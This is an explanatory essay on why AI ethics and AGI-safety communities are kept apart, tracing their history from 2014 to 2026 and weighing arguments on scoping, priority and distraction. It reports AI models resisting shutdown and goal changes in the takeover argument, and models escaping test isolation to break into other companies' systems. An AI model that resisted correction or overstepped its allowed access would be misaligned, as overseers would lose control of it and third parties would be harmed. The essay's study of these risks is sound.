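# Near-term trustworthy AI and long-term AGI risk: why some practitioners keep them apart, and what that gains and loses

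## What do the two conversations cover, and what divides them?

People who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take part in one of two conversations. One is about whether the systems that companies and governments already use, for instance to rank job applicants or read medical scans, are accurate, fair, private and secure. The other is about whether people could keep control of AI much more capable than today's. Outsiders often take the two for a single field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so until 2022, when he took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), thinks the remark is exaggerated but truer than one would wish.

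### The basic terms

Trustworthy AI is work to make AI systems accurate, robust, fair, explainable, private and accountable. A hospital does this kind of work when it checks, before buying a scan-reading program, whether the program misses more tumours in women than in men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is accurate and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. The European Commission expert group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and its seven requirements also include human oversight and the well-being of society. Neither list excludes very capable future systems. NIST counts the ability to shut a system down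 among the practical approaches to safety, and the European list mentions future generations. But NIST also wants developers to balance the characteristics according to a system's context of use, and a system that hasn't been built has no such context yet.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. One such system could do a tax lawyer's desk work on Monday and a chemist's on Tuesday, without its makers building anything new. There is no agreed definition more precise than that. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, with tests for each. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this standard because, it argues, human thinking is not general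 in any meaningful way. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). So a researcher who leaves AGI out may be leaving out something hypothetical or something already on sale, depending on the definition.

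An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that most people in the AI debate have extinction in mind. They describe two routes to such a catastrophe. People might cause one with AI, deliberately or by accident. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that a system designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Alternatively, an AI might pursue its own goals that conflict with human survival.

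The AI ethics research community focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. A typical study measures whether a face-analysis program makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The AI safety research community focuses on keeping capable systems aligned with what people want, controllable and hard to misuse. One of its proposals is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue over an answer that is too hard for a person to check, and the person judges which copy defended its position better. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises the contrast as control for AI safety and justice for AI ethics.

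The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term "AI safety" should cover every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. By their definition, the hospital's check is AI safety too. They accept that researchers in the field often talk as if AI safety dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems. People who contrast AI safety with AI ethics have this narrower sense in mind.

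### Leaving AGI out, ranking it lower, calling the risk unreal

Someone who says "I don't work on AGI" might hold any of three positions, and critics regularly answer the wrong one.

The mildest way to separate the two conversations is scoping, which means deciding which systems and harms a piece of work covers without judging the rest. The legal scholar Edward Parson and his co-authors confined a 2019 project to AI impacts of intermediate scale and time horizon because their expertise lay there and others had paid those impacts less attention. People who worry about AGI also limit their scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers only safety measures that developers can build into current frontier systems, and leaves out slower foundational research. The stated reason is that nobody knows how soon AGI will come, so developers need measures ready at any time.

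A stronger position is that AGI deserves less priority than other problems, which a person can hold while believing that the risk is real. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes five speakers who rank climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI-enabled conflict above an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, ranks AGI risk higher. He thinks AI replacing humans as the leading intelligence is a more serious threat than discrimination, though he also says discrimination needs urgent attention. Others doubt that early work can achieve anything. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. His objection is about what anyone can usefully do now, so it would still apply if the danger turned out to be real.

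Another view is that the risk is not real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, dismissed it as a "ghost story". Defending this view requires finding a flaw in the argument for the risk, which isn't necessary when deciding what a project will cover.

If the risk from AGI is unreal, it deserves no priority, and practitioners can leave it out of their work. But the risk could be real and still not deserve priority, and leaving it out of one's work doesn't imply that it is unreal. How probable the risk is also matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in decisions made now. Many of them name AI as the largest existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively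 more attractive causes, even if the doubts fall well short of a refutation.

In practice, people combine the claim that AI's existential risk isn't real with the claim that discussing it distracts from other harms. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that dwelling on it draws attention away from more important things. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, likewise has "illusion" in its title and distraction in its subtitle. But the two claims are independent, since a real risk could still distract people from other harms and an illusory one might distract nobody. They also need different evidence, because how AI systems behave bears on whether the risk is real, while evidence about newspapers, budgets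 and legislators bears on whether it distracts.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. It found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. The first two figures add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Presumably these people think somebody should study catastrophic risks but see no reason for most people to worry about AGI yet. The sample is weak, since only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Still, the overlap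 suggests that researchers don't simply divide into those who take AGI risk seriously and those who dismiss it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each one engages with the other field. Open hostility was rare in these papers, with only 32 classed as "radical confrontation", meaning an effort to discredit the other side. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But the bottom score on their scale goes to any paper that never addresses the other field, such as a paper on bias in loan decisions whose authors have never thought about AGI. Most of the 95.4% could therefore be papers that simply kept to their own topic.

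### Four dimensions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

The customary labels for the two conversations are "near-term" and "long-term", and they hide more than they explain. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions that other researchers had given and found four different things in them:

- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
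- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society, or at effects much further into the future?
- Certainty: are the effects fairly well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is "much more advanced". Under these definitions, a harm that today's AI will cause only in thirty years is neither near-term nor long-term.

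All four vary by degree. There are many stages of capability between a program that filters job applications and a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Effects can arrive in five or ten years, between the present and the far future, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected this period because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" covers it. Certainty grows as evidence comes in. Extremity depends on how many people a harm reaches and how badly it hurts them.

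The dimensions do affect one another. Anyone who wants to work on the largest harms will probably have to accept some speculation, since the best-understood harms tend to be the ones already happening. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this trade-off between extremity and certainty is a large part of why the two communities are separate. They also describe differences that agreeing on a timeline would not settle. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first will probably work on fairness, whatever they expect of future AI, while someone who expects sudden leaps in capability will want to prepare early.

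### Four cases

The table places four cases on the four dimensions. The placements are judgements from the definitions, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not make them.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring system | Today's, and narrow | Mostly immediate | High | Serious for the people rejected; larger if many employers buy the same system |
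| Lasting mass surveillance with today's tools | Today's | Begin now, could last generations | High for the tools, low for how long it lasts | A whole population |
| An AI agent that leaves its test environment | Recent, well short of superintelligence | Begin at once; later effects depend on what the agent does | Middling | Anything from a nuisance to a disaster |
| A takeover by superintelligent AI | Far beyond today's | Permanent; start date disputed | Low | The highest possible |

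The hiring system is near-term in every respect. A company trains it on past hiring decisions that favoured men, and it learns to favour them too. An auditor can find this bias by comparing how often the system rejects equally qualified men and women.

The takeover is at the other end. Swoboda and colleagues lay out, step by step, the usual argument that it could happen. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a powerful AI may end up with a goal that differs from theirs. Whatever that goal is, the AI will probably try to keep running, gather resources and stop others from changing its goal, because these things make almost any goal easier to reach. It may also improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier. When people notice the mistake and try to switch it off, it resists, and by then it can out-plan them. The takeover gets a low mark for certainty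 because so many steps have to hold. Even a low probability of losing everything may justify a great deal of effort, so certainty and extremity need separate columns.

Surveillance is hard to classify as either a near-term or a long-term risk. A government could build the system with cameras, face recognition and language models that read private messages, none of which requires any advance in AI, so the risk is near-term by capability. But a state that can identify every organiser of a protest before it happens might stay in power for a very long time, and in the extreme case this is the inescapable dystopia Ord describes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list surveillance among the social harms, next to bias, and again among the catastrophic ones, next to bioterrorism. It is doubtful how long such a regime would last. A longtermist who thinks in thousands of years may reply that regimes fall and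 that a few bad decades, however terrible, are a different kind of problem. That objection is fair, but it depends on how long regimes last, not on how capable the AI is.

The escaped agent fails to fit for other reasons. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, and developers test such systems in closed-off computer environments. An agent that gets out and breaks into another company's server has caused an ordinary security incident, and such escapes have already happened. It has also escaped its makers' control, which is a small-scale version of what proponents of the takeover argument expect from a far more capable system. The researchers Seth Baum calls "presentists", who put existing AI first, and those he calls "futurists", who put radically transformative AI first, would both have good reason to study the case, but under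 the usual labels each group could leave it to the other.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the argument about dates

The labels are most harmful when people take "long-term" as a forecast. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on why an AI much smarter than people might be catastrophic and why preparation should start early. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded in September 2016 with an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

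Etzioni's evidence was a one-question poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, polled 193 of its fellows, quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asking when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat.

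Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the poll had included no question about a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was close, and thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Those surveys did include a question about harm, and more than half of the respondents, drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers, saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's numbers would have supported the opposite headline equally well, since 75% of the respondents expected superintelligence to come eventually.

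Both sides could accept every date in the poll and still disagree, because they differed over how long preparation takes, which a poll about arrival dates cannot test. Suppose superintelligence is 40 years away. If making it safe takes 30 years of research, work has to start within ten years. If it takes five, there are 35 years to spare and Etzioni is right to be calm. Two advocates of early research had already made this point in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did, but still wanted research because they thought preparation would take several decades.

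Etzioni answered Bostrom's argument only later, in an article summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. The article lists warning signs that would come before AGI, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, and Etzioni held that once they appeared there would still be ample time to build off-switches and agree on limits. This addresses the central point of Bostrom's argument, but it would be wrong if AGI followed the warning signs sooner than that work could be finished. The earlier exchange had ended in November 2016, more politely than it began. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and said that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

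The label "long-term" has since started to mislead in the other direction. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021, researchers tended to think AI was decades away from being able to rival humanity for control. By 2024 many leading experts thought it might reach that point within the decade, and Häggström proposed that people stop calling the subject "long-term".

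## How did the two conversations come apart?

Work on fair algorithms and work on superintelligence both took shape around 2014, with little contact between them. Open argument began in 2016, when two scholars accused the AI field of worrying about the wrong thing. The argument reached newspapers and governments in 2023, and it started again in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

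### 2014 and 2015: a workshop, a book and a letter

In December 2014, one of machine learning's main conferences hosted a one-day workshop in Montreal on fairness, accountability and transparency in the field. Its organisers were reacting to the growing use of machine learning in hiring, health care, education and policing. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (NeurIPS), cites a White House review of big data from the same year, which had warned that decisions made this way could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended and was thrilled that the workshop existed. She wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014) that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them.

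In *Superintelligence*, published that same year, Bostrom worried about a machine that would pursue the wrong goal too effectively. The concern among the people in Montreal was that ordinary programs would repeat old discrimination in loans or policing.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Bostrom and Etzioni, who would argue with him in print in 2016. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the document that accompanied the letter, sorted the research into a short-term and a long-term list.

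| Topic | Short-term list | Long-term list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Which jobs machines will take first, disruption of markets such as insurance, policies for people who lose work, better measures than GDP | No entry |
| Law and ethics | Liability for self-driving cars, how machines should weigh harms, autonomous weapons, privacy, the duties of computer scientists | No entry |
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Mathematical proofs for safety-critical software | Proofs for systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times over |
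| Validity: is the specification what people want? | A cleaning robot told to collect dirt might dump it and collect it again | Giving a system human values across many domains; systems that manipulate their own reward signal |
| Security | Outsiders who manipulate or exploit an AI system | "Containers" for an AI that might itself behave like an attacker |
| Control | Handing over between a self-driving car and its driver | Systems that don't resist shutdown; limits on gathering resources |

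The same four technical headings appear on both lists, and the long-term entries mostly extend the short-term ones to more capable systems. Russell and his co-authors asked only for "a modest investment" in the long-term list, which they compared to buying home insurance without expecting the house to burn down. They didn't say which list mattered more, so there was not yet much to disagree about.

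Neither list includes discrimination by algorithms, although the Montreal workshop had met only six weeks earlier. The closest entry is a remark that income gaps from automation might fall along lines of race, class and gender. In 2015, "short-term" therefore meant self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. It hardly covered discrimination, the subject around which AI ethics researchers were starting to build their field.

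### 2016: the "blind spot"

In October 2016, a month after Etzioni's article, Crawford and Calo (2016) published the comment "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. Kate Crawford studies the social effects of technology, and Ryan Calo is a legal scholar. Both had helped to organise the workshops behind that year's White House report on AI. Calo had also given feedback on the 2015 research priorities, so he had already had contact with the other side.

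Hospitals and courts already used AI systems, but there was no agreed method for measuring their lasting effects on people. For example, one program predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Someone who tested the program only against those records could easily have missed the mistake, because finding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

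Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", in which researchers would trace a system's effects on everyone it touches, from design through to regulation, and ask whether anyone should build it at all. They discussed superintelligence under "thought experiments", alongside the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. They considered thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and complained that hypothetical cases had dominated public debate.

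The summary printed above the article went further, saying that fears about AI's future impacts were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". This is an early version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The article gives good evidence that deployed systems were doing harm, such as an investigation that found a tool used by judges wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. It gives no evidence that researchers would have studied such tools more if they had heard less about superintelligence.

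Over the next few years each side built up its own literature and meetings. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out an agenda for safety researchers in 2016. The fairness workshops grew into the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, first held in New York in February 2018. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* described it as deliberately broader than the earlier workshops. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of face-analysis programs appeared in its proceedings. In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others published a paper on the dangers of large language models. They called the models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, a model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding what they mean.

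### 2023: two letters and an editorial

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The following week the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time asking all AI labs to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), its stated reason was the chance of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper, among other research.

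Gebru, Bender and colleagues criticised the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They argued that the harms of "so-called AI" already existed and came from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

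They also objected to who was behind the letter. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and associated it with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Both groups wanted the AI companies restrained, and their proposals partly overlapped, but they disagreed about whether the problem was a machine that might slip out of control or a business that was already behaving badly.

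The second public warning, issued on 30 May, was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. The statement did not mention discrimination, which Hinton ranked as the lesser threat, or any other present harm. Unlike the March letter, it contained no request to stop any work, and the heads of leading AI companies could sign it without changing their plans.

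In June *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal had published the distraction hypothesis seven years earlier as the opinion of two contributors, and now its editors adopted it as their own. They also made an accusation about motive, writing that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. That motive is plausible for the May statement, given who signed it. It fits the March letter badly, because a six-month halt to training would be unlikely to attract investors.

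The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the 2015 letter, answered the editors in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By his rough figures, airline passengers accept one serious accident per ten million flights, and he would treat that as the upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. Anyone who dismisses the risk therefore has to be extraordinarily sure, and Price doesn't believe that a journal's editors can be that sure.

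Price's principle is a good argument for having somebody study the risk. It helps less in deciding how much money or public attention the risk should get, which is what most of the critics cared about. Richards and colleagues, writing the same summer as the editorial, accepted that some research on extinction should continue and objected only to making it a global priority. They pointed out that governments spend relatively little on asteroid strikes, a known extinction risk. Price's answer to such comparisons is that experts give an AI disaster a much higher probability. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the disaster is, which neither an editorial about distraction nor a principle of risk management can settle. One of Richards's co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, had also signed the 2015 letter.

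### Bender: there was nothing to split

By July 2023 journalists were asking about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. Bender (2023) rejected the word in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* because it implies that the two groups had once been one, which she denied. She didn't regard them as two sides of a debate either. In the opening, reposted by the website OODA Loop, she describes one group as people making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and the other as people who investigate and address actual harms.

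The events of 2014 and 2015 mostly support Bender's account of the history. The fairness workshop and *Superintelligence* had different origins, and the research priorities of January 2015 left out the workshop's subject. None of the four people who wrote the stochastic parrots reply appears among the letter's prominent signatories. But "schism" is a fair description of what later happened among some of those who signed. Etzioni and Agüera y Arcas both signed the letter, which recommended long-term safety research alongside other work, and both later argued in public against the alarm over superintelligence. They came from mainstream AI research, which belonged to neither of Bender's groups.

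In her second objection, she assumes that the fears are fantasies, which makes it more a judgment than a historical explanation. Bristow and colleagues prefer the phrase "two overlapping communities". They think the tensions had existed for years and that the letters, press coverage and social media posts of 2023 made them more visible.

### September 2026: Coxon, Hubinger and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he objected to researchers seeing the danger clearly and carrying on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.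 He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone, but he didn't claim that the companies' safety work was fake.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Other current and former staff joined in (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Days earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

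Within two days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), addressed to a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against smears and accepted his account of what people inside the companies believe, but didn't treat him as an authority on whether they are right. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he has never seen a convincing account of how even a hostile superintelligent machine would manage to kill everyone. He said such an account would have to deal with how wars work, which he thinks the people who warn of extinction know nothing about.

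Marcus also argued that a decade of extinction warnings had made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because each new warning prompts investors to "toss in billions more". Investors did put in billions, but the companies' products were also improving and selling over that decade, and he gave no evidence to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the sales.

Sebastian Benthall, who had written about the 2018 fairness conference, took a more analytical line in Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He started from a standard formula:

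*R = H × E × V*

Here *R* is the risk, *H* the probability of a hazard, *E* the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* how vulnerable that is. Benthall observes that in the usual story, where somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the hazard is the virus. He argues that if such a virus is possible, somebody may invent it later without AI, so people who fear it should demand better public health institutions and liability rules. He thinks virologists and social scientists have more to say about these matters than people who test language models.

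His formula also shows why AI would still matter. Suppose AI made it ten times likelier that somebody builds the virus within the next 20 years. *H* would be ten times larger, and so would *R*, even though the virus does the killing. Better vaccines would lower *V* and are worth funding, but what raised *H* would still need attention. If AI brings the virus forward by a few months, Benthall is right that it changes little, but if it brings the virus forward by several decades, people lose time they could have used to prepare defences. He recognised that Hinton feared something different, that an AI would dominate humanity for its own purposes. He thought this called for research into how societies resist domination, including how people might sabotage an AI's supplies of power and parts.

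The science writer Philip Ball replied in October with *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball 2026). He was puzzled that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a panic when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had been saying much the same for years. He argues that the industry has trained the public to regard its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. For Ball, the real counter-argument concerns this framing and not "numbers or probabilities". The framing may well explain why Coxon got so much airtime. But how the public came to listen to Hubinger has no bearing on whether his 10% is about right, and if it is far too high, somebody has to show why.

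### What had changed since 2023

The 2023 statement gave no dates, so critics could treat extinction as a problem for the distant future, as *Nature*'s editors did with "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The newer warnings gave time frames. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Critics could no longer dismiss these warnings as remote and had to argue that the predictions were wrong.

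The suspicion that the fear was a marketing trick had also weakened. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. In 2026 Marcus wrote that there was good reason to think people at some of the companies meant what they said, and even Ball thought the technology giants had come to believe their own myth. Benthall remarked that the warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, though an employee's announcement that his company has no plan for controlling its future product would not obviously help a share sale.

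In 2026 people also disagreed about the same incidents, whereas in 2023 the two sides had mostly cited different evidence, one pointing to biased systems and the other to future AI. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test got past their isolation and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and Coxon named this among his reasons for speaking out. Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. It first attributed them mainly to botched test set-ups, then in September put more weight on the models' reckless reasoning. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, found specialists who were less alarmed by the same events. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits called them security incidents and thought that better security practice was an easier place to start than alignment. His company and Anthropic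 were among more than 100 organisations that signed a letter calling for joint work on cyberdefence.

The complaint about expertise had become central. In 2024 Price had advised the public to listen to the experts, as managers at NASA and its supplier Thiokol should have listened to Thiokol's engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. But those engineers were predicting the failure of a part they had designed. Coxon and Hubinger know how companies build AI models, but their prediction also depends on biology, war and politics. Marcus and Benthall are right that the companies' staff have no special authority on those subjects, though the critics have none on what the next models will be able to do.

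The older charges had barely changed. Marcus still held that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse, and Ball quoted Bender objecting to how journalists decided who counted as an expert in the news coverage. The partial agreement on remedies also remained, and it got about as little notice as in 2023. Benthall supports regulating AI. Marcus had told his readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that by October he was warning that AI would lead to deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks would be enough. Coxon, too, had said that the companies shouldn't be left to decide alone.

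## Why do some practitioners confine their work to systems already in use?

Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that people who choose to work on present-day AI do so for quite different reasons. Some want to help people alive today. Others think advanced AI is too distant or too hard to predict, or that today's problems are as serious as anything to come. Some practitioners also answer to clients, find the idea of AGI confused, or distrust the people promoting it. A good answer to one of these reasons often doesn't address the others.

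### Harms that people can measure

Practitioners can test their fixes on systems already in use, but not on systems that don't exist yet. For example, an engineer who finds that a loan program turns down too many women can change the program, run it again and see whether the figures improve.

The best-known version of this argument is Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars, which he made in early 2015 while working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined a colony on Mars hundreds of years from now, overcrowded and polluted, with people dying. To anyone who asked how he could not care about them, his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now", and he said the same about AI turning evil. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

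Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. Programs had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different methods.

Russell gave two answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in October 2019. The first was the point about preparation time from the dispute with Etzioni. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Second, he thought the comparison with Mars was false because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without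 considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Russell is right that people are already on their way to superintelligence, but in 2015 nobody knew what kind of program it would be, so early research could easily have prepared for the wrong one. The planners of a Mars trip, by contrast, know what lungs need, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Russell's own work is partly an example of the difficulty. In 2019 he thought the central mistake was to build machines that pursue a fixed objective specified by people. Four years later, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate forum, Russell (2023) observed that the leading language models learned by imitating people instead, and that nobody could tell what objectives they had picked up. He thought this made the situation worse. He also credited the new methods with roughly human-level translation,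 the task Ng had used to show how far off such AI was. He concluded that it is far better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. That is a good case for some early research, provided its funders accept that part of it will be wasted.

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, made a stronger case at the same forum, because hers would hold even if AGI were close. She argued that laws against present harms would also prepare the country for later ones (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). These laws would require developers to test their systems, report the results and disclose what data they used. They would also establish what she calls refusal, the option not to use an AI system or to stop using it. Regulators who had learned to enforce such rules for biased medical software would have the staff and legal powers to deal with more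 serious harms.

She also called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable", which is less convincing. Nobody can test in advance whether AI will kill everyone, but much of that fear breaks down into smaller claims that researchers can test. For example, they can test whether a particular model helps people design poisons, and Haven praised them for having done so.

Haven's argument about preparation also depends on which risks people test for. A rule that makes lenders compare approval rates between groups will never reveal whether a model would copy itself to another computer, so someone has to decide to test for that. Haven's proposals would allow such a test, and she mentions the risk of AI hijacking critical infrastructure. A practitioner who looks only at harms that have already happened would have no reason to run it.

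Another reason Ng starts with actual uses is that he thinks a technology's danger depends on the product it goes into. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a car or an armed drone. Lawmakers regulate those products, and restricting powerful motors as such would make little sense. Ng likewise wanted rules for medical devices and loan software but not for large AI models. In his view, a model that engineers are still testing in a data centre, with no users, is a technology and not yet an application.

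The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this distinction, because OpenAI's models caused that harm during a test, before anyone had turned them into a product. If Ng replied that a security test is itself an application, then almost anything a developer does with a model would count as one, and the distinction would no longer be a reason to exempt the development of large models from regulation.

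### Duties to users, clients and regulators

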